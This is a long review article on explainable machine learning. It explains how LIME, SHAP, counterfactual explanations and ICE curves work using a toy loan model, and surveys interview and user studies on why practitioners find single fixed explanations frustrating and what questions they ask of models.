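# Why single, fixed explanations of machine-learning predictions frustrate the people who use them

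## What a one-off explanation contains and how it is computed

Explainable machine learning is a field of research that studies how to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of the work concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. A training procedure fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. The model then takes the features of a new case and returns a number, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan.

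People can read some models directly. A small decision tree, for example, is a set of if-then rules that a bank clerk could follow for each applicant. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, or with several hundred trees that vote together. For such models, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training without changing the model. Practitioners are people who use a model or its explanations at work, such as doctors, policy researchers and data scientists. They usually get a one-off explanation, a single fixed output that they can read but not question. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues found in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) that many practitioners dislike this.

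A local explanation concerns a single prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all cases. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, notes in *Managing explanations* (2025) that global explanations matter mostly to the people who build, check and regulate models, while a customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one. A subgroup explanation falls between the two and covers a defined set of cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know why a lung-cancer model rates certain women over 65 as high risk.

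The two most common post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, are both local. Each assigns every feature a number, called a feature attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction. The two methods compute these numbers differently, which can be shown with a very small model.

### A loan model with two features

Suppose a bank scores applicants on two features only. Let s be +1 for a self-employed applicant and −1 for a salaried one, and let d be +1 for a long loan and −1 for a short one. The model is

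score = 0.5 + 0.2 · s · d

and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0.5.

| | Long loan | Short loan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Salaried | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A long loan helps self-employed applicants and hurts salaried ones, which statisticians call an interaction. Neither loan length nor employment type is good or bad on its own. The prediction to explain is the score of 0.7 for a self-employed applicant who wants a long loan.

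### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A complicated model may be almost linear near a single case, so LIME uses a simple linear model to approximate it there.

The published software specifies many details that the idea leaves open. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes them for tabular data. With numerical features and default settings, the procedure runs as follows.

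1. It cuts the range of each feature into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each.
2. It generates 5,000 artificial cases. For each feature it picks a bin at random, then a value inside that bin.
3. It runs the model on every artificial case and records the predictions.
4. It gives each artificial case a weight, which shrinks with the number of features that fall in a different bin from the real case. If k features differ, the weight is exp(−k / 2ν²), where the "kernel width" ν is a setting that controls how fast the weights fall off.
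5. It fits a linear model to the weighted predictions. The inputs to this linear model are ones and zeros: one if the artificial case shares the real case's bin on that feature, zero if it does not. The fitted coefficients are the explanation.

The software draws each feature independently, so the artificial cases lose the correlations in the training data and can include people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Two real cases that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but a case that crosses a bin boundary can get a completely different one. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), binning before sampling also makes the artificial cases resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, so the weights have to correct for this.

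Still, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, LIME recovers coefficients proportional to the true ones when the model is linear, and gives zero weight to features the model ignores. They also found misleading artefacts when the model is a decision tree. Ribeiro and colleagues had themselves warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case.

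The loan model is of that kind. Its features have only two values, so they need no bins, and the artificial cases spread evenly over the four cells of the table. If a case that differs from the applicant in one feature has weight w, a case that differs in both has weight w². Least squares then gives each feature the coefficient 0.4 · (1 − w) / (1 + w). With the default kernel width as Garreau and von Luxburg state it, √(0.75 × number of features), w is about 0.72 and each coefficient is about +0.07. For the same loan model, a very narrow kernel would push both coefficients towards +0.4, and a very wide one would push them towards zero.

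At the default width, the fitted linear model also predicts 0.56 for an applicant whom the loan model scores at 0.7. This gap is a failure of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does.

### SHAP and the reference population

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which requires the attributions and an average prediction, the "base value", to add up exactly to the prediction being explained. LIME does not meet this requirement. SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the base value.

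To apply the rule, SHAP needs to know what the model would predict from only some of the features. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input. So the software fills the blanks from a reference population, also called the background dataset, which is usually a sample of the training data. For a set of features S it keeps the real case's values on S, copies all the other values from a row of the reference population, and runs the model. It repeats this over the reference rows and averages the results. Call that average v(S). With M features in all, the attribution of feature i is

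φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i joins the set. The factorials weight these changes so that the result equals an average over all the orders in which one could reveal the features one at a time.

The loan applicant's two features can be revealed in only two orders. Before either is revealed, the average score is 0.5. If employment comes first, revealing that the applicant is self-employed leaves the average at 0.5, because half of the filled-in loans are long (0.7) and half are short (0.3). Revealing the long loan then raises the score to 0.7, so employment contributes nothing and loan length contributes 0.2. In the opposite order, these contributions are swapped. Averaged over both orders, each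 feature contributes +0.1, so the applicant's score is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7.

If the applicant switches to a short loan, the score drops from 0.7 to 0.3. No one would expect a drop of 0.4 from an attribution of +0.1, but the attribution is still correct. It is a share of the 0.2 difference in score between this applicant and the average applicant, while the 0.4 is the difference between this applicant and one particular alternative.

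Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, attributions from SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds to a change in a feature. A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. This is a worst-case result over a broad class of models, and it does not apply to simple cases. For a linear model with independent features, as Lundberg and Lee note, the attribution is the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the effect of a change.

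The choice of reference population matters as much as the formula. If the same loan applicant is compared only with other self-employed people, half of whom have long loans, the base value is again 0.5. Employment now gets 0, because everyone in the comparison is self-employed, and loan length gets +0.2. Yet a move to salaried work would still lower the applicant's score by 0.4.

The same happens with real data. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) took one applicant from a public credit dataset and computed SHAP values against all applicants, against those who had repaid and against those who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature in the first two comparisons. Against the defaulters, the number of late payments and the use of existing credit lines mattered more, and the contribution of credit use changed sign. They also explained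 a model's valuation of a football goalkeeper, whose reflexes raised his value compared with all players but lowered it compared with the best goalkeepers. Each of these results is correct for its own comparison. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), comparing an older man with the general population puts heavy emphasis on his age and sex, while comparing him with other older men shows what sets him apart from them.

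SHAP values also depend on how one fills in the features left out of the calculation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with averages that account for correlations between features, then proposed treating the features as independent to make the calculation manageable. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), the two versions can differ greatly when features are strongly correlated.

### Counterfactual explanations and ICE curves

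A counterfactual explanation is another kind of local explanation. It describes a small change to the input that would change the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed the idea for automated decisions, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received one on £45,000. The software searches for an altered case that is as close as possible to the real one and gets the other outcome. There are usually several. In the loan model, a self-employed applicant who asks for a short loan scores 0.3 and is refused. Asking for a long loan or taking a salaried job would raise the score to 0.7. Each change alters only one input, but asking for a long loan is much easier than changing jobs. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering a varied set of counterfactuals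 and considering what a person can alter.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies. The software runs the model on a range of values for that feature while holding all the others fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced these plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* as a remedy for an older global plot, partial dependence, which averages all the individual curves and can hide the differences between them. In the loan model, the curve for a self-employed applicant rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as the loan gets longer, while the curve for a salaried applicant falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so their average is a flat line at 0.5. Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in Boston housing data. On average, the age of the houses in a district hardly affected the predicted price, but the individual curves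 tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

Each kind of explanation therefore has its own scope, meaning the conclusions it can support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) lists four things that a credit applicant might want to know: which features mattered most, whether each one pushed the score up or down, which way the score would move if a feature increased, and what to change to reach a given score. Local attributions support answers to the first two, ICE curves to the last two, and a counterfactual only to the last. When features interact, however, the effects shown by separate ICE curves cannot be added together. For the self-employed applicant with the long loan, changing either of those features alone lowers the score by 0.4, but changing both leaves it the same.

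### What reaches the user

Users see little of this computation. They usually get a bar chart of the top features. In Ribeiro and colleagues' medical example for LIME, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. SHAP's standard chart for a single case, described on the documentation page *waterfall plot*, starts at the base value and adds one red or blue bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. By default it has at most ten rows, one of which combines the least important features. The practitioners Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed concentrated on the top five to eight features. For the loan applicant, the chart would have two equal bars, each marked +0.1.

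A reader cannot tell from the bars what assumptions are behind them, including who was in the reference population, how the software filled in missing feature values and, with LIME, how wide the kernel was.

The bars also come without a margin of error, although one exists. Exact SHAP values require a number of feature sets that doubles with every added feature, so general-purpose versions of the software work from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by rerunning the explanation for the same model and applicant with fresh reference samples of 100 rows, the size that SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. For one applicant whom a neural network confidently rejected, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second. On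 a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs for the same type of network disagreed about the most important feature in 43% of comparisons, but on two much smaller datasets the leading feature stayed the same in 96 to 97% of runs.

Summarising the reference population by a few typical rows makes the chart steadier, but Hwang and colleagues found that the steadier charts often had a different top three features from charts based on the full training data. A user who sees only one chart can't detect any of this. The error in LIME's approximation is easier to estimate, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users the estimate. But BIS finds no universally accepted measure of correctness for explanations in general.

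The explanation also doesn't show how the model treats other cases. The loan applicant's two bars might suggest that long loans raise scores, but long loans lower scores for salaried applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature can be important in one case and unimportant over the whole population, or the other way round. Software can average the attributions over a group of cases, but in the loan model the positive and negative values cancel, so both features average zero over all applicants.

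Finally, a one-off explanation omits how the prediction would change if an input changed, as SHAP's documentation acknowledges. Its example is a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability, which is odd because capital gains are income. The documentation notes that a chart of one case cannot show the effect of changing the capital gain, so it uses a scatter plot of many people, in which small gains lower the prediction more than no gain does. The scatter plot takes one more line of code, which someone who has only the single-case chart cannot run.

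## What practitioners said in interviews

The evidence that practitioners dislike one-off explanations comes largely from interviews that Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2022. Other researchers had already asked designers of AI products what users want to know, and had turned the answers into a bank of typical questions. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead interviewed 26 practitioners who work with the explanations themselves. Each interview lasted half an hour and followed a list of questions, with room for other topics. Fourteen of the practitioners were medical doctors who also do research and use explanations to study models that diagnose diseases ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. The other 12 were policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals.

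All 26 interviewees had used local methods such as LIME and SHAP. Sixteen had more than a year's experience with explanation tools, and the rest had about six months to a year. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method. Even so, 21 looked at the sign of an attribution, for example to see whether an applicant's salary counted for or against a loan, and 19 compared features by sign, rank and size. A positive sign does not mean that a higher salary would help, but someone who has never learned how SHAP works may not realize this.

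### Likes and complaints

All 26 respondents valued having some insight into deep-learning models. Twenty-one liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction, 19 liked seeing which features mattered most, and 18 liked comparing features by importance. Most complaints were about what respondents could not do with an explanation once it was displayed.

| What current explanations lack | Disliked the lack (of 26) | Called it an important improvement (of 26) |
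|---|---|---|
| A conversation | 25 | 25 |
| A way to follow up | 24 | no separate count |
| Information on the explanation's accuracy | 24 | 24 |
| Custom questions | 23 | 22 |
| Subgroup explanations | 21 | 24 |

Three of these complaints overlap. Anyone who wants a conversation presumably also wants to follow up and ask their own questions, so the counts of 25, 24 and 23 are hardly separate findings. But the complaints do place different demands on a tool. Follow-up questions, such as whether the model relied on similar features for the previous patient, require the tool to keep track of the explanations it has shown, while users' own questions may be ones its designers did not foresee. One respondent found it "extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation" for each prediction and be unable to follow up.

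A conversation would not resolve the complaint about accuracy. "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" said one respondent, who worried about relying on a wrong explanation and about ignoring a right one that would have given more insight. Both worries would remain because a system that answers questions by running LIME or SHAP inherits their errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a dialogue system would inherit several weaknesses of current methods, including explanations that change when someone reruns them and settings, such as LIME's kernel width, that are hard to choose. They point to one partial remedy, a Bayesian version of LIME that reports a confidence value with each attribution, but it covers only local explanations.

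One respondent who wanted explanations for subgroups asked, "Why is all explanation work focused on local explanations?" This person knew of only one algorithm for explaining subgroups, MUSE, and thought it needed a lot more work. Subgroup explanations are the only item in the table that more people called important than had complained about lacking, so some respondents evidently liked the idea without having missed it before.

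### What they wanted from a dialogue

The interviewers asked what other features explanations would need for comfortable everyday use. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up some form of interactive dialogue at this point, before anyone had suggested it. Only the other two had to be asked whether they would prefer a dialogue to a single explanation, and one of them said yes. Many respondents imagined treating the model like a colleague, who can say why they made a diagnosis or judged a loan to be risky. They agreed on five requirements:

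- Users should not have to learn or write commands to get an explanation (24 of 26).
- The system should say how accurate the explanation is (24).
- It should remember the context and allow follow-up questions (23).
- It should respond in real time (21).
- It should decide which explanation method to run, so that users need not name one (17).

The first requirement is about convenience. Respondents contrasted a conversation with writing and debugging code. A dashboard, a point-and-click screen with several kinds of explanation, would also spare them the code. The published interview questions compare a conversation only with a single explanation, so the answers do not show that practitioners would prefer a conversation to a dashboard.

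Real-time answers are difficult because LIME and SHAP have to run the model many times, and a question about a group of patients requires even more runs. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest computing some explanations in advance or spreading the work over several machines. The last requirement, which had the least support, would hide the choice of method, which affects the answer because LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same prediction.

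From the interviews and their own views, Lakkaraju and colleagues derived five design principles for interactive explanations:

1. The system should understand a continuing series of requests and match each one to a suitable explanation.
2. Its responses should be informative and put the explanation in context.
3. It should give a reliable indication of confidence with each explanation.
4. It should reduce the work of getting an explanation, and ideally remove the need for code.
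5. It should interpret each request in the light of the earlier exchanges.

In its fourth principle, the paper warns that adding a layer of language on top of the explanation methods can introduce mistakes, because the system can misunderstand a question or run the wrong explanation. None of the principles mentions subgroups, although 24 respondents had called subgroup explanations important and the paper's lung-cancer example concerns a subgroup.

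### How far to trust the counts

The sample of 26 people is small, but that is not its main weakness. If it were random, the 24 who wanted a dialogue would imply that between about 76% and 98% of all such practitioners do, a large majority even at the low end. But the sample is too small to rank one complaint above another when their counts are as close as 21 and 24.

The sample was probably not random, and the paper gives almost no detail on how the researchers found the respondents, what they told them beforehand, or how they coded half an hour of talk as "liked" or "disliked". These details matter most for the 24 who raised dialogue unprompted, because their answers would be much less surprising if the invitation had described a project on conversational explanations. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), an earlier interview study, reports its methods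 more fully. Its sample was not random either, since the researchers recruited 22 people through industry contacts and then through those people's contacts. They recorded more than 19 hours of interviews and had professionals transcribe them. Two of the researchers coded a subset separately before comparing notes, and the third made an independent pass.

The respondents in 2022 were also describing a tool they wished for but had not tried. One predicted that dialogue would "totally revolutionize" the use of machine learning in medical science. People can be wrong about what would help them, and some later researchers have instead observed what people do with explanations. Xuan and colleagues, for example, tested whether participants noticed when an explanation could not answer a question.

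The researchers also had an interest in the result. Their paper proposes a design for a dialogue system, and a talk abstract from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists four of the paper's five authors among the people behind TalkToModel, one such system. The interviews may still be accurate, but this interest makes independent confirmation more valuable.

The paper appeared before chat assistants were common, and its example of an existing conversational system is Siri, which it describes as taking no account of earlier turns. The respondents' answers deserve more weight because they were not repeating a fashion, but the respondents also had little experience of fluent answers that are wrong. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that people now experience explanations as dialogue while researchers still study them as static objects. Their paper is a position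 piece built on three illustrative scenarios, so it does not show what practitioners would say today, but the same interview questions could well get different answers.

### Who else wants to question a model

Hong and colleagues heard some of the same wishes two years earlier from people in different jobs. They interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, including 17 data scientists and machine-learning engineers. Several described good explanations as a kind of dialogue between a user and a model. A design manager at a software company wanted the ability "to perturb it, to ask it questions" more than he wanted to see inside the model. The head of machine learning at an internet company lacked tools to find out why a model's output did not keep rising with a feature, as she thought it should. An engineer in transportation wanted an easy, interactive way to check the explanations he was given.

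The design manager wanted to know what the model would do in a given scenario and what it had done in past ones. He was doubtful about asking it why. He said people give terrible answers when asked why they interpreted something as they did, and he thought it a mistake to expect more from a complex model. The doctors and policy researchers in the 2022 study, by contrast, looked forward to asking "why did you make this decision?" as they would ask a colleague. The design manager's questions are easier to answer correctly, because software can run the model on the altered case and report the result, as an ICE curve does.

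In many companies, people already ask follow-up questions, and other people answer them. For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, then at IBM Research, interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting firm they call TechCorp. The employees, who built text-analysis systems for clients, said that clients come back for an explanation when a result surprises them, for example when a list of leading medical experts lacks a name they expected. One data scientist's clients ask whether they can change the feature named in an explanation and, if not, how knowing about it helps their business. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that explanation is iterative and interactive, and that calling a model simply "explainable" or "not explainable" misses this.

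In a counterexample from the same interviews, a product manager had shown business users a LIME chart with percentages, which confused them, partly because the numbers did not add up to the model's confidence. They asked for "just a text summary", which is simpler but still a one-off explanation. Other employees deliberately withheld information, to protect the firm's technology or because an explanation of workplace posts could reveal who wrote them. A tool that answered any question would make it harder to withhold such information. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not interview any clients, so the clients' views reported here are second-hand.

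For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, and heard less about dialogue. They sorted the difficulties into eight categories, none of which was the inability to question an explanation. The most common were communicating with non-technical people, mentioned by ten participants, and the lack of standard approaches, mentioned by seven. Yet some participants had built partial substitutes for dialogue, such as custom dashboards for different audiences and "what if" explanations for customers. These practitioners produce explanations for others, and they seem to regard answering questions as part of their job.

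Some users are satisfied. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten novices and ten machine-learning experts DashAI, a tool that builds models without programming and offers partial dependence plots, a global ranking of features and SHAP. After sessions of about an hour, the median participant strongly agreed that the explanations were useful and accurate, and agreed that they were complete and detailed enough. The experts were more critical of the detail and completeness, though the overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. An hour of set exercises tests explanations less thoroughly than the months of work behind the 2022 complaints. But by removing the need to write code, DashAI also met one of the two most popular requirements from those interviews, and it did so without a conversation.

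The wish for interactive explanations also seems to persist once people have used them. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 user studies and found that interactivity makes explanations seem more useful but takes users longer. Dialogue is only one of the review's three groups of interactive techniques, so this finding supports interaction in general more than typed conversation.

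### Needs that the 2022 study did not count

Practitioners interviewed in companies raised two needs that are missing from the 2022 counts. One is help with comparing models. The data scientists Hong and colleagues interviewed often understood a model by comparing it with an earlier version or with a rival trained on different features, but they had few tools for this. A chart of one prediction by one model, or a conversation about that model alone, does little to help with such comparisons.

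Practitioners also wanted explanations that people can act on. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that a list of the top ten features is not very useful if a doctor can do nothing about any of them. The doctors she worked with had named five things they always look at, and wanted those shown beside the prediction. At a bank, sales representatives wanted to know how to turn a refused loan into an approved one. They can't learn this from a feature attribution, as we saw with the loan model, but they can from a counterfactual explanation. Some of the frustration with one-off explanations may therefore come from getting the wrong kind of explanation, which is easier to fix than the lack of a dialogue.

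### Not knowing whether an explanation is right

The complaint about accuracy has the best independent support of any from 2022. Many of the practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed had experimented with LIME and SHAP, and were generally uneasy about them because the results were unstable and the methods opaque. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results differed greatly from run to run, depending on the random seed and the features he used. He found SHAP consistent, but would not say that it was good enough. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP with new reference samples, they found that its consistency also has limits.

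Different explanation methods can also contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about such disagreements and then measured how often they occur, according to a summary by Habiba and colleagues. Krishna also worked on TalkToModel, so this study is not fully independent of the 2022 one.

The closest match to the doctors of 2022 is a small German study. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, recruited eight physicians from the epilepsy departments of two hospitals. The physicians had long experience of the diagnosis in question but very little of AI. They read ten reports on real patients who had lost consciousness, and decided whether the cause was an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. For each patient they then rated three explanations of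 a diagnosis, all written out as sentences:

- one named two features that pointed to the diagnosis, chosen mainly with LIME;
- one was counterfactual, and described what would have made each of the other diagnoses more likely;
- one gave reasons for ruling the other diagnoses out.

The physicians found the explanations reasonably easy to understand, and the first kind the most plausible. But they mostly gave all three kinds low ratings when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. In interviews afterwards, they said they did not feel able to trust the explanations because they had received no information about their quality and reliability, or about the uncertainty of the prediction. They also disliked getting the same three kinds for every patient, however clear or difficult the case.

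These explanations were already in plain language, so natural wording alone did not settle the physicians' doubts. Liedeker and colleagues also listed interactive explanations as an interview topic but report no answers about them. Their study therefore supports the complaint about accuracy but provides no evidence about dialogue.

The physicians were asking for two different things: the uncertainty of the prediction (whether the patient has epilepsy) and the fidelity of the explanation (whether the model relied on the features the explanation names). An explanation can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who saw a single confidence figure beside the chart would not know which of the two it measured.

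Fidelity is a problem only for post-hoc explanations. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only models that people can read directly. They do not have to check whether an explanation reflects the model, because the model is its own explanation. For everyone else, the problem now extends to explanations that AI models write themselves. *ExCritique* (2026) includes interviews with nine AI practitioners and researchers about how they judge explanations from language models and vision-language models, and why doing so is difficult for a whole dataset. Three of them had never had to judge such explanations and drew on similar work, such as evaluating translations.

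Participants in the DashAI study, by contrast, strongly agreed that the explanations were accurate, though it is hard to see how they could have known this from the charts alone. The doubts in the other studies came from people who had rerun the software or were deciding whether to rely on it in front of a colleague.

### Explanations for groups of cases

No other study discussed here reports a demand for subgroup explanations. The closest finding comes from Hong and colleagues, who observed that data scientists tested their models on individual cases or small groups of cases whose correct output they knew, and looked for unusual cases where the model might fail. The data scientists described this as a way of working and did not complain about a lack of group explanations. When asked what they lacked for neural networks, they mentioned the root causes of errors, the boundaries between decisions,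 and a global structure that describes how the model works. TechCorp's clients wanted a high-level overview first and details of single results later, with nothing in between.

Later papers can make support for subgroup explanations look wider than it is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) says users want explanations for subgroups, custom questions and information about correctness. Its source for all three is the 2022 study, so the evidence of demand for subgroup explanations still comes from the same 26 interviews. The paper also calls the respondents "non-experts", which is misleading for doctors and policy researchers who had worked with these tools for about six months or more.

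Perhaps the other studies don't report this because most of their participants build models. A data scientist who wonders how a model behaves for women over 65 can at least select those rows and examine them with a few lines of code, but a doctor who receives one chart per patient has no way to do so.

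## Follow-up and custom questions: what people ask

The doctors and policy researchers in the 2022 interviews complained that they could not follow up on an explanation or ask their own questions. These two complaints call for different software. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a high risk of readmission, and her doctor, after seeing a chart of the features that contributed most, asks, "And if her income were higher?" This is a follow-up question, and a tool can interpret it only if it has recorded which patient and which prediction the doctor was looking at. The calculation is easy, since the tool only has to change one input and run the model again.

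"Does the model treat night-shift patients differently?" is a custom question. Anyone can understand it without having seen the chart, but nobody has prepared a computation to answer it. The doctor or the tool has to specify which patients count as night-shift workers, whom to compare them with, and whether "differently" means higher predicted risks, more errors or a reliance on other features. If the hospital's records don't include working hours, the question may be impossible to answer.

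Some questions are both follow-up and custom. "Is that also true of other night-shift workers?" depends on the previous answer and requires a new computation. But a tool may handle only one of the two kinds. For example, a chatbot with a dozen prepared answers can keep track of a conversation but can't answer most custom questions.

A question counts as custom if the designers didn't foresee it. If people mostly asked the same few questions, designers could prepare an answer to each. Several research groups have collected questions to find out whether people do.

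### The XAI question bank

The best-known collection of users' questions about AI is the XAI (explainable AI) question bank, from Liao, Gruen and Miller's *Questioning the AI* (2020). They started by listing the questions that existing explanation methods could answer, borrowed categories from earlier research on how people question software, and arrived at nine types of question. They then showed these types on cards to 20 designers and user researchers at IBM and asked which of these questions users of their AI products ask.

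The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Another 22 were specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 went into a tenth category, "others", which included questions about how the system changes over time, questions about what a technical term means, and follow-up questions, such as why the model uses a certain feature at all.

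Liao and colleagues also matched each type of question to the methods that can answer it. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a guide for product teams that names particular methods. The table combines both papers, with examples from the loan model.

| Type | Example | Does a local feature attribution answer it? | What else does |
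|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did this applicant get this score? | Yes | Similar cases, rules |
| Why not | Why did she not get the loan? | No | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to be that | What would have to change for her to get it? | No | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | No | Rules that guarantee the prediction |
| What if | What if she asked for a short loan? | No | ICE curve |
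| How | How does the model score applicants in general? | No | Global feature ranking, rules, a simple tree that imitates the model |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | No | Accuracy figures, uncertainty estimates |
| Data | Which applicants did the bank train it on? | No | Documentation |
| Output | What should I do with the score? | No | Documentation |

LIME and SHAP therefore answer one type of question in nine. That type is important: the designers often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top and reported such questions for every product. But they also said that people tend to ask why after a surprising result, when they want to know why they didn't get the result they expected. A designer who worked on a sales tool found LIME's answer unsatisfying. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but it left open the follow-up question, "would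 it be different if it was a skinny cut?" One more run of the model would answer that.

The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI. The performance questions in the bank are about the accuracy of the model, and none of the nine question types covers whether the explanation is correct. The low ranking therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2022 interviews, in which 24 of 26 practitioners wanted to know how accurate an explanation was.

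The bank's obvious weakness, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge, is that designers from a single company were speaking for their users. In two later studies, researchers asked the users themselves. For the 2021 guide, Liao and colleagues asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know from a model that predicts events such as unplanned hospital stays. They asked 54 questions in total, from three to twelve each. The participant who asked twelve, and who had worked a good deal with AI, wanted to know a patient's main risk factors and what care had worked for patients with the same risk profile. The guide files this second question under "how to be that", next to questions that a counterfactual could answer. But to answer it, a tool would have to find similar patients, look up their treatment and compare the outcomes, so a designer who knows a question's type may still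 not know what to compute.

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians use a program that searches museum collections for similar images. The art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes each while they worked on their own research, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then tried to match the art historians' comments to the 49 questions in the bank and had to add 11 new ones, such as what a button does, which museum a picture comes from, whether the system learns from the person using it, and who is responsible for it. Many of these concern the software as a whole and would hardly occur to someone who studies explanation methods.

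The researchers also found some of the existing questions hard to tell apart, and often assigned the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" If trained researchers who can discuss each case confuse these questions, a program that has to match a typed question to a list will confuse them too.

### What people typed to a chatbot

People may ask different questions when they can get answers. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built dr_ant, a chatbot that discusses a random forest model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Users could describe a passenger, get the predicted chance of survival, and ask about it in their own words. The chatbot could give two kinds of explanation, a chart of feature contributions and a plot equivalent to an ICE curve, but users could also ask questions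 it could not answer. It kept some of the conversation in memory, so if a user typed only a number, it used the context to determine whether this was an age or a ticket price.

Kuźba and Biecek collected over 1,000 dialogues. They used some of the early ones to improve the chatbot, then analysed 621 from a two-week period, after removing irrelevant conversations and those with fewer than three user messages. The median dialogue had seven user messages and the longest had 83. Each count below is the number of dialogues with at least one question of that type.

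| Type of question | Example | Dialogues (of 621) |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my chance so low? | 73 |
| What if | What if I travelled in the 1st class? | 72 |
| What the system knows | What do you know about me? | 57 |
| The data | How many women survived? | 54 |
| Importance of features | Does gender influence the survival chance? | 31 |
| How to improve | What should I do to survive? | 24 |
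| Comparison of groups | Which class has the highest survival chance? | 22 |
| Best or worst cases | Who is most likely to survive? | 20 |
| The model itself | Which algorithm is it, and how accurate? | 14 |
| Why two passengers differ | (no example given) | 1 |

Even "why" came up in only 12% of the dialogues. The counts add up to 368, so at least 253 dialogues contained none of these questions. In many of those, the user presumably just entered a passenger's details and asked for the odds.

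Users of dr_ant asked "what if" almost as often as "why", whereas the IBM designers had recalled only three user questions about altered cases. dr_ant could answer such questions, but the designers' products mostly could not. Liao and colleagues had suspected something like this, noting that people may start to want a kind of explanation once they know it exists. But dr_ant's users were not typical either. Most came from the data science community, and some may have seen a demonstration of what the chatbot could do. dr_ant also prompted users to ask what the system knows by offering that question as a button.

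Several questions, such as how many women survived or which class did best, required a custom calculation over a group of passengers, which neither of dr_ant's prepared explanations provides. Users also asked about nationality, race and income, which the model did not use. Telling them that the model did not use income would be true but misleading, because income correlates strongly with ticket class and fare, both of which the model included.

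People also asked follow-up questions, such as "what about other passengers" or "what about Jack", the hero of the film. These questions make sense only after an answer about someone else. No one asked a follow-up question about the plots.

### Questions to a hidden expert

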